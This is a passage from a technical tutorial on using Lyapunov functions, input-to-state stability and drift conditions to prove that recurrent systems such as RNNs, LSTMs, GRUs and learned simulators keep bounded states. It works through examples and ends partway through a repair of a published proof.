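# Lyapunov functions as proof that a recurrent system stays bounded

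## Recurrent systems, bounded trajectories and Lyapunov functions

A recurrent system computes its next state from its present state and an input, then applies the same rule again. In discrete time the rule is

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)),

where k = 0, 1, 2, … counts the steps, the state x(k) is a vector of n real numbers, u(k) is the input at step k, and f is a fixed function. The sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), … is the trajectory that starts at x(0). A trajectory is bounded if some ball of finite radius contains all of it.

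A Lyapunov function is a tool for proving that a system stays bounded without computing its trajectories. It assigns a non-negative number to every state. If that number falls whenever the state is far from the origin, the state cannot grow without bound. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced these functions in his 1892 doctoral thesis on the stability of motion, and engineers began using them for aerospace guidance during the Cold War. Researchers now also apply them to recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a state from each element to the next.

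### The network equations

The plain recurrent neural network (RNN) has the rule

x(k+1) = φ(W x(k) + B u(k) + b).

Here W is the n-by-n matrix of recurrent weights, B is the matrix of input weights, b is a constant vector (the bias), and φ is an activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately. With φ = tanh, every coordinate lies between −1 and 1 after one step, however large W is. Activation functions with bounded output are called saturating. Examples are tanh and the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), whose values lie between 0 and 1. The popular ReLU, φ(s) = max(0, s), does not saturate. A single ReLU neuron with W = 2 and no input or bias goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit.

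Two other common designs use gates, vectors with entries between 0 and 1 that scale other vectors coordinate by coordinate. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, write both as systems of the form above. In the equations below, ∘ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and every W, U and b is a weight matrix or bias that training sets. The state of the long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a pair of vectors, the cell state c and the hidden state h:

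- g_j(k) = σ(W_j u(k) + U_j h(k) + b_j) for j = f, i, o: the forget, input and output gates
- c(k+1) = g_f(k) ∘ c(k) + g_i(k) ∘ tanh(W_c u(k) + U_c h(k) + b_c)
- h(k+1) = g_o(k) ∘ tanh(c(k+1))

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) makes do with one state vector x and two gates:

- g_j(k) = σ(W_j u(k) + U_j x(k) + b_j) for j = z, r: the update and reset gates
- x(k+1) = g_z(k) ∘ x(k) + (1 − g_z(k)) ∘ tanh(W_c u(k) + U_c (g_r(k) ∘ x(k)) + b_c)

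The state of a plain tanh network is therefore always bounded. Boundedness has to be checked when part of the old state reaches the new one without passing through a saturating function, as c does in the LSTM.

### What goes wrong when the state grows

The simplest failure is numerical overflow. The 32-bit format common in machine learning can't represent values above about 3.4 × 10^38. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *KDA+*, pretrained Gated DeltaNet-2, a recurrent language model design whose state is a matrix, on sequences of 64K tokens. Three of eight runs failed when the loss became NaN (not a number). In a replay of one failed run, the state grew until it overflowed at token 52,736, and non-finite values then reached the loss. Another run finished normally even though one entry of its state had reached 3.157 × 10^36, about a hundredth of the limit, so a normal loss curve is poor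 evidence that the state is small.

Learned simulators have a related problem. A learned simulator is a network that advances a physical system, such as the atmosphere, by one time step. To forecast further ahead, users feed each output back in as the next input (a rollout), which turns even a memoryless network into a recurrent system. Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, describe how small errors can compound until the predictions diverge to unbounded values, making long-run averages of the simulated system meaningless. Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, trained simulators on trajectories of a few hundred steps and ran them for thousands. The standard versions diverged when started from conditions unlike the training data.

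Pervez and Locatello also point out that errors can grow for a while in a system that eventually damps them. Take the linear system x(k+1) = A x(k), where A has rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). The spectral radius of A, the largest modulus of its eigenvalues, is 0.5, so every trajectory decays to zero. Its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector in one step, is about 10. Starting from (0, 1), the length of the state grows from 1 to about 10, stays near 10 for another step, and then falls to about 7.5 and 5. The size of the bound therefore matters as well as its existence.

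Users also run networks for more steps than the training covered. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, measured the state of Mamba-2, a recurrent language model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. In the 130-million-parameter version, the spread of the state's entries at position 8,192 was almost twice that at position 2,048. The size of the state was probably not the reason the model did poorly on longer texts. After a little further training in which sequences started from the final state of other sequences, the model handled much longer texts, although its state was larger than before at almost all positions. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute the poor performance to states that did not occur in training. A proof of boundedness rules out runaway growth but does not solve that problem.

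### A running example

One equation in one variable shows most of what makes the subject awkward:

x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + 2 tanh(x(k)).

Half of the old state carries over, and a saturating feedback term adds or subtracts at most 2. There is no input.

An equilibrium is a state that the rule maps to itself. Here that means x = 4 tanh(x), whose solutions are 0 and, to three decimals, ±3.997. Each step multiplies a small deviation from an equilibrium by roughly the slope of the rule there, 0.5 + 2(1 − tanh²(x)). At the origin the slope is 2.5, so deviations grow and the origin is unstable. At ±3.997 it is about 0.503, so deviations roughly halve at each step and both equilibria are stable. This is the one-dimensional case of the linearisation test. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) sets out the test for n dimensions, where the spectral radius of the matrix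 of partial derivatives replaces the slope and the threshold is still 1.

A trajectory from 0.1 runs through 0.249, 0.613, 1.399, 2.470 and 3.207 and settles at 3.997. One from 100 comes down through 52, 28, 16, 10 and 7 to the same place. Nothing escapes, and the reason is short. Since tanh never exceeds 1 in size, |x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(k)| + 2. Applying this k times gives

|x(k)| ≤ 0.5^k |x(0)| + 4(1 − 0.5^k),

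which is never more than the larger of |x(0)| and 4. Every trajectory is bounded, even though the origin is unstable.

### Boundedness and its stronger relatives

Several properties are easy to confuse with boundedness. Most of them can be ordered from strongest to weakest: contraction, input-to-state stability, global asymptotic stability, ultimate boundedness, and boundedness of every trajectory. Each of these implies the next, but none implies the one before it.

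A system is ultimately bounded if there is one bounded region that every trajectory eventually enters and never leaves. Each trajectory is then bounded, because it passes through only finitely many states before it enters the region for good. The converse is false. In the system x(k+1) = −x(k), a trajectory that starts at 5 alternates between 5 and −5, and one that starts at 1,000 alternates between 1,000 and −1,000. Every trajectory is bounded, but no single bounded region eventually contains them all. The running example is ultimately bounded because, by the inequality above, every trajectory ends up between −5 and 5.

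A set is forward-invariant if no trajectory leaves it once inside. If the set is bounded, every trajectory that starts in it is bounded too, but trajectories that start outside it may not be. Under x(k+1) = x(k)², the interval from −1 to 1 is forward-invariant, but a trajectory that starts at 2 goes to 4, 16, 256 and so on. The existence of a bounded forward-invariant set therefore does not imply ultimate boundedness. The converse does hold, because the points of any single trajectory of an ultimately bounded system form a bounded forward-invariant set. A bounded forward-invariant set that also attracts every trajectory is called a trapping region, and the interval from −5 to 5 is one for the running example.

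An equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable if it meets two conditions. First, trajectories that start near it stay near it, meaning that for every distance ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that a trajectory starting within δ of it never gets further than ε from it. Second, every trajectory converges to it. Global asymptotic stability implies ultimate boundedness, because every trajectory eventually stays within distance 1 of the equilibrium. The converse is false, since the running example is ultimately bounded but has three equilibria, and Bof and colleagues note that a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium is the only equilibrium of its system.

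Inputs bring in a further notion. A system is input-to-state stable (ISS) if

‖x(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, k) + γ(U),

where U is the largest size the input reaches, β grows with the starting size and fades to zero as k increases, and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. Bounded inputs then give bounded states. With zero input only the fading term is left, so the origin is globally asymptotically stable.

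The converse is false. *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior* (Sontag, 2021) gives a continuous-time counterexample, dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)u, in which every solution decays to zero when u = 0 but blows up when u = 1. A discrete-time counterpart is x(k+1) = (0.5 + u(k)) x(k), which halves the state when u = 0 and multiplies it by 1.5 when u = 1. Sontag points out that linear systems don't have this problem, but gated networks are nonlinear, and their input also multiplies the state.

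ISS also requires more than bounded states under bounded inputs. If we add an input u(k) to the running example, the state stays bounded whenever the input does, by the same argument as before. But the system is not ISS, because at zero input most trajectories go to ±3.997 rather than to the origin. This matters because some engineers train networks with a penalty that pushes the weights towards an ISS guarantee. Bonassi and colleagues warn that the penalty makes sense only if the system being modelled has a similar property, which excludes systems with locally unstable equilibria.

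Contraction compares trajectories with each other. Any two of them, under the same input, must move closer together at every step, in some fixed norm and by at least a fixed factor ρ < 1. The fixed factor is essential. Under x(k+1) = √(x(k)² + 1) any two distinct non-negative states move closer at each step, yet every trajectory grows without limit, roughly like √k. With the factor in place, and if zero is an equilibrium at zero input, comparing x(k) with the zero state gives

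‖x(k+1)‖ ≤ ρ‖x(k)‖ + ‖f(0, u(k))‖.

The first term shrinks the old state and the second depends only on the input, so for continuous f the system is ISS.

Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, show that a stable system need not be contracting. Their map x(k+1) = x(k)/√(x(k)² + 1) has the explicit solution x(k) = x(0)/√(k x(0)² + 1). Every trajectory converges to zero, but only at the rate 1/√k, which is too slow for contraction by a fixed factor. With an added input term u(k), the map is input-to-state stable (ISS) but still not contracting. Another of their examples shows that contraction does not guarantee bounded trajectories when the driving term grows. In x(k+1) = x(k)/2 − k/2 − 1, the distance between any two trajectories halves at every step, but all trajectories tend to minus infinity, with the one from 0 running through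 −1, −2, −3 and so on.

### Lyapunov's idea: a quantity that falls

The energy of a pendulum with friction is never negative and never rises, so we can tell without solving the equations of motion that the pendulum cannot swing higher and higher. Lyapunov realized that any suitable function of the state can be used in place of physical energy.

For a system without input and with an equilibrium at the origin, Bof and colleagues ask for a continuous function V that is zero at the origin, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

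V(f(x)) − V(x) ≤ 0.

The sublevel sets of V, where V is at most a given number, are then forward-invariant. If V is also radially unbounded, meaning that V(x) goes to infinity whenever |x| does, the sublevel sets are bounded, and so is every trajectory. If V also falls strictly everywhere except at the origin, the origin is globally asymptotically stable. For Tran and colleagues' slowly converging map, V(x) = x² satisfies these conditions because it falls by x⁴/(x² + 1) at each step.

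Lyapunov exponents, unlike Lyapunov functions, measure the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate or converge. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt, 2020) uses them to study how stably networks train. A positive largest exponent indicates chaos, but the trajectories can still be bounded, as in the random tanh networks of *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz, 2025), whose coordinates stay between −1 and 1.

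In the running example, no function V can decrease strictly everywhere except at the origin, because x = 3.997 is a fixed point and V keeps its value there. Boundedness only requires V to decrease outside some bounded set, which is called a drift condition. Tang and colleagues build their simulator around such a condition, using an energy that decreases until the state enters a sublevel set it cannot leave. In the running example, V(x) = |x| is enough. It rises from 1 to 2.02 at x = 1, but it falls wherever |x| > 4, because the next state has magnitude at most 0.5|x| + 2, which is then less than |x|.

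A certificate is a function V together with a check that the required inequalities hold. A test is conservative if it rejects some systems that have the property in question. Searching for a V that proves the origin globally asymptotically stable is a conservative test for boundedness, because it must reject the running example, which can be certified as bounded in one line using the function |x|.

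## The general theorem: what it proves and what it assumes

The running example stays bounded because |x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(k)| + 2. The same argument works in any number of dimensions if a non-negative function V takes the place of the absolute value. Take a system without input, x(k+1) = f(x(k)), and suppose that every state x satisfies

V(f(x)) ≤ λV(x) + c,

where λ and c are constants with 0 ≤ λ < 1 and c ≥ 0. One step gives V(x(1)) ≤ λV(x(0)) + c. A second step gives V(x(2)) ≤ λ²V(x(0)) + λc + c. After k steps,

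V(x(k)) ≤ λ^k V(x(0)) + c(1 + λ + … + λ^(k−1)) ≤ λ^k V(x(0)) + c/(1 − λ),

because the infinite series 1 + λ + λ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − λ). The influence of the starting state fades, and the level L = c/(1 − λ) remains. The sublevel set where V ≤ L is forward-invariant, since V(x) ≤ L implies V(f(x)) ≤ λL + c = L.

To get a radius, we have to compare V with distance. If V(x) ≥ a|x|^p for some positive a and p, then

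|x(k)| ≤ ((λ^k V(x(0)) + L)/a)^(1/p),

and every trajectory eventually stays within any radius larger than (L/a)^(1/p). For the quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric positive definite matrix, p is 2 and a is the smallest eigenvalue of P.

In the running example, V = |x|, λ = 0.5 and c = 2, so the ultimate bound is 4, less than 0.1% beyond the outermost equilibria. The theorem also limits how long a trajectory can take to get close to this bound. A trajectory that starts at 100 is within 4.01 of the origin by step 14.

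The bound depends on the constants as well as the function. With V = x², the example satisfies V(f(x)) ≤ 0.25x² + 2|x| + 4, and we have to absorb the middle term into the other two. Using 2|x| ≤ 0.25x² + 4 gives λ = 0.5, c = 8 and L = 16, which is again a radius of 4. Using 2|x| ≤ 0.5x² + 2 is also valid but gives λ = 0.75, c = 6 and L = 24, a radius of about 4.9.

### Falling only far from the origin

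The inequality above must hold at every state, whereas a drift condition restricts V only outside some bounded set B. If V is also radially unbounded, and V(f(x)) ≤ M for every x in B, where M is finite, two conclusions follow.

- If V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) for every x outside B, every trajectory is bounded.
- If V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) − δ for every x outside B, with one fixed δ > 0, the system is ultimately bounded.

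The first follows from how V changes in a single step. V does not increase if the state is outside B, and its next value is at most M if the state is inside B. So V(x(k)) never exceeds the larger of V(x(0)) and M, and x(k) stays in the sublevel set at that level, which is bounded because V is radially unbounded.

For the second, V decreases by at least δ at every step outside B and cannot become negative, so the trajectory reaches B after at most V(x(0))/δ steps. One step later V is at most M. It never exceeds M again, because a step from outside B lowers V and a step from inside B leaves it at M or below. The set where V ≤ M is therefore a bounded region that every trajectory enters and never leaves.

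The first condition does not give ultimate boundedness. For example, x(k+1) = −x(k) satisfies it with V = |x|, but |x| never shrinks. LaSalle's theorem, which Bof and colleagues include in their account, can sometimes prove more. If V is continuous and never rises on a closed, bounded, forward-invariant set, trajectories in that set approach the largest invariant subset of the states where a step leaves V unchanged. Take f(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₁/2) and V = x₁² + x₂². The step from (0, 1) to (1, 0) leaves V unchanged. But this happens only when x₁ = 0, and the origin is the only state on that line whose trajectory stays on it. So every trajectory converges to the origin.

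The fixed margin δ also matters. Suppose f moves every positive x halfway down to the next whole number strictly below it, so that 1,000 goes to 999.5, then 999.25, then 999.125. Suppose also that f mirrors this for negative x and that f(0) = 0. Then |x| falls strictly at every state except 0, yet the trajectory from 1,000 never gets below 999 and the one from 1,000,000 never gets below 999,999, so no single bounded region eventually contains every trajectory. Such a map must be discontinuous. For continuous networks, strict decrease is enough. If f and V are continuous and V falls strictly everywhere outside an open bounded set B, every trajectory enters B, because one that never did would have a limit point outside B at which V did not fall.

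The inequality with λ and the drift condition with δ are closer than they look. The first implies the second, because V drops by at least δ wherever V(x) ≥ (c + δ)/(1 − λ). In the other direction, replace V by W = 2^V. Subtracting δ from V multiplies W by 2^(−δ), so

W(f(x)) ≤ 2^(−δ) W(x) + 2^M

at every state, with λ = 2^(−δ). The price is the size of the numbers, since W grows exponentially where V grew linearly.

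### What fails without each assumption

Radial unboundedness is the easiest assumption to overlook. Under the system x(k+1) = 2x(k), every non-zero state grows without bound. Let V(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴), which is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. Then V(2x) = 4x²/(1 + 16x⁴), which is less than V(x) exactly when |x| > 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Starting from x = 1, V takes the values 0.5, 0.235 and 0.062 and tends to zero while the state goes to infinity. Since V never exceeds 0.5, the inequality V(f(x)) ≤ λV(x) + c holds even with λ = 0 and c = 0.5, for this map and every other map on the line. This bound on V does not bound x, because the sublevel sets of V contain arbitrarily large states.

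It is not enough for V to grow in only some directions. For f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁/2, 2x₂), the function V = x₁² falls to a quarter of its value at every step, but any nonzero x₂ doubles and so grows without bound. Sontag (2021), in *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows*, proves that a continuous positive definite function is radially unbounded exactly when all its sublevel sets are closed and bounded. If the system is defined on only part of the space, V must also go to infinity at the edge of that part.

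The number M in the drift theorem has no counterpart in continuous time. A lemma in *Linear Matrix Inequalities for Ultimate Boundedness of Dynamical Systems* (2015) shows that if a quadratic V decreases along the solutions of a differential equation whenever the state is outside a certain ellipsoid, then that ellipsoid is invariant and attractive. A continuous path can't escape because it would have to cross the boundary, and V decreases just outside it, whereas a discrete-time trajectory can jump over the boundary.

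For an example, take

f(x) = max(x/2, 10 − 10|x|).

A trajectory can leave the interval from −1 to 1 even though |f(x)| is less than |x| everywhere outside it. The trajectory from 0 jumps to 10, comes down through 5, 2.5 and 1.25 to 0.625, and jumps out again to 3.75. It then passes through 1.875 and 0.9375 back to 0.625, and repeats that cycle forever. The largest value of |f(x)| for |x| ≤ 1 is M = 10, so |x(k)| never exceeds the larger of |x(0)| and 10. The drift theorem gives a tighter bound here than the inequality with λ and c. With V = |x|, that inequality requires c ≥ 10 to cover x = 0 and λ ≥ 0.5 to cover large x, so the smallest bound it can give is 20.

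M must also be finite. *ISS-Lyapunov Functions for Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems* (Grüne and Kellett, 2014) gives an example where it is not. With its input held at 1, the system has f(0) = 0, f(x) = 1/|x| for 0 < |x| < 1, and f(x) = 1/(2|x|) for |x| ≥ 1. Whenever |x| ≥ 1, the next state is at most half as large. Yet the trajectory from 0.5 runs through 2, 0.25, 4, 0.125 and 8, and its peaks keep doubling. Each fall brings the state closer to zero, so the next jump is higher. The map is not locally bounded, meaning it sends some bounded set to an unbounded one.

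A continuous f cannot do this, because a continuous function is bounded on every closed and bounded set. The plain RNN, the LSTM and the GRU all have continuous update rules, so their M is always finite and only has to be computed. Grüne and Kellett have control engineering in mind, where discontinuous rules are common. A controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, or that rounds its output to a few levels, can switch abruptly between actions.

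### Discontinuity and small errors

The theorem holds for a discontinuous map if the map is locally bounded, but the result may be fragile. Let f(x) = 0 if |x| < 1 or x is a whole number, and otherwise let f(x) be |x| rounded up to a whole number and then doubled. From 1.5 the state goes to 4 and then to 0, and every other trajectory also reaches 0 within two steps. The function V(x) = |x| + |f(x)| certifies this because it is radially unbounded and satisfies V(f(x)) ≤ 0.8V(x), with c = 0.

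With an error of 0.001 added at every step, the trajectory from 1.5 becomes 4.001, 10.001, 22.001, 46.001 and so on to infinity. Any smaller positive error has the same effect, so a system can converge exponentially without disturbances and still diverge under arbitrarily small ones.

The weak point is the discontinuity of V, which is 4 at x = 4 but about 14 at x = 4.001. Suppose instead that V changes by at most K|e| whenever the state changes by e. An error of at most ε at each step then raises V(f(x)) by at most Kε, and the ultimate level rises from c/(1 − λ) to (c + Kε)/(1 − λ). In the running example K = 1, so errors of up to 0.01 move the bound from 4 to 4.02. Computer arithmetic introduces errors of this kind through rounding, which is a practical reason to prefer a continuous certificate.

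### Systems with inputs

A recurrent network in use receives an input at every step, and the bound should depend on how large the inputs are. The standard tool is the ISS-Lyapunov function. It satisfies

α₁(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(|x|) and V(f(x, u)) − V(x) ≤ −α₃(|x|) + σ(|u|)

for every state x and input u. Here α₁, α₂ and α₃ are continuous functions that increase strictly from zero to infinity, and σ is continuous and increasing with σ(0) = 0. Jiang and Wang (2001), in *Input-to-state stability for discrete-time nonlinear systems*, show that a system is ISS exactly when a smooth function of this kind exists.

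The drift theorem turns the inequality into a bound. Let U be the largest size of the input, and let r be the radius at which α₃(r) = 2σ(U). Where |x| ≥ r, the decrease α₃(|x|) is at least twice the input term, so V does not rise. Where |x| < r, V was below α₂(r) and the input adds at most σ(U). Therefore

V(x(k)) ≤ max(V(x(0)), α₂(r) + σ(U)),

and α₁ converts this into a bound on |x(k)|. As U shrinks to zero, so do r and the second term.

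A fading effect of the starting state is easier to see in the form V(f(x, u)) ≤ λV(x) + σ(|u|). Iterating as before gives

V(x(k)) ≤ λ^k V(x(0)) + σ(U)/(1 − λ).

Grüne and Kellett prove that every ISS system has a V of this form for any chosen λ between 0 and 1, even if f is discontinuous. They add that the decay rate of the trajectories cannot be inferred from λ. The slowly converging map x/√(x² + 1) from Tran and colleagues is an example. Set V(x) = |x|e^(−1/x²), with V(0) = 0. Each step adds exactly 1 to 1/x² and does not increase |x|, so V shrinks by a factor of at least e ≈ 2.718 every time, while x(k) decays only like 1/√k. V is so flat near the origin that a tiny change in x produces a large relative drop in V.

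The requirement that α₃ grow to infinity also matters. Consider x(k+1) = x(k) − tanh(x(k)) + u(k) with V = |x|. Without input, V decreases by tanh|x| at each step, which is always less than 1, and every trajectory converges to zero. The state also stays bounded if the inputs stay below some limit less than 1. But a constant input of 2 adds more than 1 to the state at every step, so the state grows without bound. Grüne and Kellett show that a bounded α₃ still suffices for ISS if its upper limit exceeds that of σ, which in this example means restricting the inputs to sizes below 1.

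Many authors use another version, in which V has to fall only when the state is large compared with the input. Sontag proves that this version implies ISS for continuous f, and applies it to steepest descent, an optimisation method, with errors in the gradient. The bound in the proof is the largest value V can take one step after the state was small, which is M again, now depending on U. Without continuity, this version does not guarantee ISS, and Grüne and Kellett use the system with doubling peaks as a counterexample. They repair this by requiring explicitly that V stay below a function of the input size after a step from a small state.

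A proof of boundedness, unlike a proof of ISS, can allow a constant c in the inequality. If V(f(x, u)) ≤ λV(x) + c + σ(|u|) and |u| ≤ U, the ultimate level of V is (c + σ(U))/(1 − λ). The running example with an added input satisfies this inequality with V = |x|, so its ultimate bound is 4 + 2U, even though it is not ISS.

### When a Lyapunov function must exist

A suitable V implies boundedness, and converse theorems show that a system that stays bounded must have a suitable V.

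For plain boundedness, the converse has a short proof. Suppose every trajectory is bounded, and let V(x) be the supremum of the distances from the origin along the trajectory from x. V is finite, and it is radially unbounded because V(x) is at least |x|. It never increases along a trajectory, because the trajectory from f(x) is part of the trajectory from x. Hence all trajectories of a system are bounded if and only if some radially unbounded V never increases along them.

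For ultimate boundedness, let B be the region that every trajectory eventually enters and never leaves, and let T(x) be the number of steps the trajectory from x takes to enter B for good. We add T(x) to the V just defined. Outside B, each step lowers T by 1, so the sum falls by at least 1. The drift theorem also requires a finite M, which exists if ultimate boundedness is uniform, meaning that trajectories from any bounded set of starting points settle in B within a common time and stay within a common bound. A compactness argument shows that this holds for continuous f in finitely many dimensions once B is suitably enlarged. An ultimately bounded plain RNN, LSTM or GRU with constant input therefore has a V that satisfies the drift condition.

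These functions are useless for proving anything about a new system, because computing them requires knowing its trajectories for all time. They can also be discontinuous. In the running example, the largest distance from the origin that a trajectory ever reaches is 0 if it starts at x = 0, but 3.997 if it starts at any other point with |x| ≤ 3.997, so V jumps at the origin.

Jiang and Wang obtained a smooth V in a 2002 paper, and Tran and colleagues restate and prove the result for systems whose rule may change with time. It concerns a closed forward-invariant set A that is uniformly globally asymptotically stable. In other words, the distance to A stays below a bound that depends only on the initial distance and the number of steps since the start, and that fades to zero. The proof adds up a function of the distance along the whole future trajectory:

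V(x) = ρ(d(x(0))) + ρ(d(x(1))) + ρ(d(x(2))) + …, with x(0) = x,

where d is the distance to A and ρ is an increasing function that makes the sum finite. Moving one step ahead removes the first term, so V falls by exactly ρ(d(x)). A last step smooths the result. For the slowly converging map above, A is the origin and the distances shrink like 1/√k. Adding the distances themselves, or their squares, gives an infinite sum, but fourth powers shrink like 1/k² and the sum converges.

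Requiring uniformity restricts the theorem when the rule changes with time, as it does in a network driven by a given input sequence. Every trajectory of x(k+1) = x(k)(k + 1)/(k + 2) tends to zero, but one that starts at step 1,000 takes 1,001 steps to halve. The theorem does not apply here because no bound in terms of elapsed steps alone tends to zero. The survey *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (2015) lists a 2003 converse theorem for stability that is not uniform in time.

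Other converse theorems cover other properties, and it is easy to quote one for a property it does not address:

- Exponential stability of an equilibrium: Bof and colleagues prove that a Lyapunov function exists in a neighbourhood of it.
- ISS: Jiang and Wang obtain a smooth V for continuous f, and Grüne and Kellett obtain a possibly discontinuous one for any f.
- Convergence of trajectories to each other, including contraction: Tran and colleagues obtain a smooth V that depends on two states and measures how far apart they are.
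- Input–output-to-state stability, where measured outputs as well as inputs limit the size of the state: Cai and Teel (2008), in *Input–output-to-state stability for discrete-time systems*, extend Jiang and Wang's 2002 theorem to it.
- ISS in continuous time with infinitely many state variables, as in systems with delays: Bachmann and Mironchenko (2026), in *Converse Lyapunov theorem for input-to-state stability of infinite-dimensional systems*, construct V under a regularity condition on the solutions.

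*Lyapunov characterization of boundedness of reachability sets for infinite-dimensional systems* (Bachmann and Mironchenko, 2026), a companion paper with an easily misread title, studies whether the set of states a system can reach within a finite time is bounded when its starting points and inputs are bounded. The equation dx/dt = x has this property, although its solutions grow exponentially. In discrete time, every system with continuous f has it, because finitely many steps cannot carry a bounded set to infinity, so the property is no evidence of long-run boundedness.

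Failing to find a V does not show that a system is unbounded. A search covers only some family of functions, such as quadratics or small neural networks, and a bounded system's V may lie outside that family. No search method can always succeed, because boundedness is undecidable for some simple classes of systems.

### Functions that fall over several steps

One way to keep V simple is to give it more time. A finite-step Lyapunov function has to fall over M₀ steps, for some fixed M₀, and may rise in between. Without inputs the condition is

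V(x(k + M₀)) ≤ λV(x(k)) + c

for every trajectory and every k. The proof is the original one, applied separately to the steps 0, M₀, 2M₀, …, to the steps 1, M₀ + 1, 2M₀ + 1, …, and so on. Each of these subsequences ends up near or below the level c/(1 − λ), so the whole trajectory does. The temporary peak can be higher, since V is unrestricted during the first M₀ steps. Local boundedness of f keeps that peak finite.

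*Relaxed ISS Small-Gain Theorems for Discrete-Time Systems* (Geiselhart and Wirth, 2018) extends the idea to systems with inputs and proves that a system is input-to-state stable (ISS) exactly when it has a finite-step ISS-Lyapunov function. Instead of continuity, it assumes that the size of f(x, u) is at most a function of |x| plus a function of |u|, both zero at zero. Every ISS system satisfies this bound, so the assumption excludes none of them.

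One of their examples is the linear system x(k+1) = Ax(k), where A has rows (1.5, 1) and (−2, −1). Its spectral radius is about 0.71, so all trajectories decay. The length of the state is not a Lyapunov function in the ordinary sense, since (1, 0) goes to (1.5, −2), which has length 2.5. The largest factor by which the system can stretch a state is about 2.87 over one step, 1.51 over two and 0.82 over three, so length works with M₀ = 3.

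Geiselhart and Wirth chose this system for another reason. If we cut the link from the second variable to the first, the first follows x₁(k+1) = 1.5x₁(k) and grows without bound. Classical small-gain theorems build a proof for a large system from proofs for its parts. They require every part to be stable by itself, so they do not apply here. A condition over several steps can account for how the parts stabilise each other.

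The example is typical of systems that decay exponentially. If |x(k)| ≤ Cκ^k |x(0)| + γ(U) with κ < 1, choose M₀ so large that Cκ^M₀ < 1. The length of the state, in any norm, is then a finite-step Lyapunov function. An ordinary Lyapunov function for the same system may have to be much more complicated, because it must encode the intermediate rises. When c = 0 and λ > 0, one such function is

V(x(0)) + λ^(−1/M₀) V(x(1)) + … + λ^(−(M₀−1)/M₀) V(x(M₀−1)),

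which shrinks by a factor of at least λ^(−1/M₀) at every single step. Finite-step functions are simple because the complexity has moved from V into the M₀-fold repetition of f.

That repetition also makes the condition hard to check. Geiselhart and Wirth suggest trying M₀ = 1, 2, 3 and so on with V = |x|, but they call the procedure "far from being an algorithm", since each trial requires an inequality that holds for all states and all inputs. In a recurrent network, taking three steps nests three layers of activation functions, and bounds on nested layers tend to loosen with depth. Recurrent Lyapunov functions relax the condition further by letting the number of steps vary from state to state.

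## Bounds worked out by hand for particular recurrent networks

A plain tanh network needs no Lyapunov function, because tanh itself keeps the length of the state below √n from the first step on. The pre-activation, meaning the vector W x(k) + B u(k) + b that enters tanh, then has length at most

‖W‖√n + ‖B‖U + |b|,

where ‖·‖ is the operator norm and U is the largest length of the input. With 100 neurons, ‖W‖ = 3 and neither input nor bias, that is 30. Larger weights raise the figure but cannot make it infinite. Networks that carry part of the old state over directly take more work.

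### A stable linear part plus a bounded part

Suppose the network has the form

x(k+1) = A x(k) + M(k),

where A is a fixed matrix and M(k) collects everything else. M(k) may depend on the state and the input in any way, as long as |M(k)| ≤ m at every step. The running example is of this kind, with A = 0.5 and M = 2 tanh(x). If a = ‖A‖ is less than 1, then |x(k+1)| ≤ a|x(k)| + m, and the general theorem with V = |x| gives the ultimate bound m/(1 − a).

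For a = 0.9 and m = 2, the bound is 20. No smaller bound holds for every such system, because the trajectories of x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + 2 converge to 20. The bound rises to 200 for a = 0.99 and to 2,000 for a = 0.999, so networks that retain their state longer have weaker guarantees. The same argument applies to some looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly.

Salem (2016), in *A Basic Recurrent Neural Network Model*, built a network around this structure. In the notation used so far, its rule is

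x(k+1) = A x(k) + W φ(x(k)) + B u(k) + b.

Training changes W, B and b, but A stays fixed. Salem wanted a network that is stable without gates, which multiply the number of parameters, and proved boundedness with a quadratic Lyapunov function. In the simplest version V(x) = |x|². With M = W φ(x) + B u + b, one step changes V by

|Ax + M|² − |x|² = −xᵀ(I − AᵀA)x + 2xᵀAᵀM + |M|².

The next step is to complete the square. Choose a matrix G with GᵀG = I − AᵀA and a vector y with Gᵀy = AᵀM. The change in V is then

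−|Gx − y|² + |M|² + |y|²,

which is negative whenever |Gx − y|² exceeds |M|² + |y|². The states where it is not negative form an ellipsoid, so V falls everywhere outside it.

In one dimension, with A = 0.9 and M = 2, the ellipsoid is the interval from about −1.05 to 20. With M = −2, it is the mirror image. The ellipsoid moves as M changes from step to step, so the proof needs one fixed region that contains all its positions. The ball of radius m/(1 − a) contains them all and, by the general theorem, is forward-invariant. Salem shows only that the Lyapunov function decreases outside the ellipsoid, which is not quite enough in discrete time because a trajectory can jump out of the ellipsoid.

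### Repairing the proof with the discrete Lyapunov equation

Salem assumes that the eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in modulus, but the calculation with V = |x|² requires the operator norm of A, its largest singular value, to be below 1. Otherwise I − AᵀA is not positive definite and no suitable G exists. For example, the matrix A with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, but it sends (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), so |x|² rises from 1 to 4.25. It rises by the same factor from every nonzero multiple of (0, 1), so no bounded region contains all the states where V increases.

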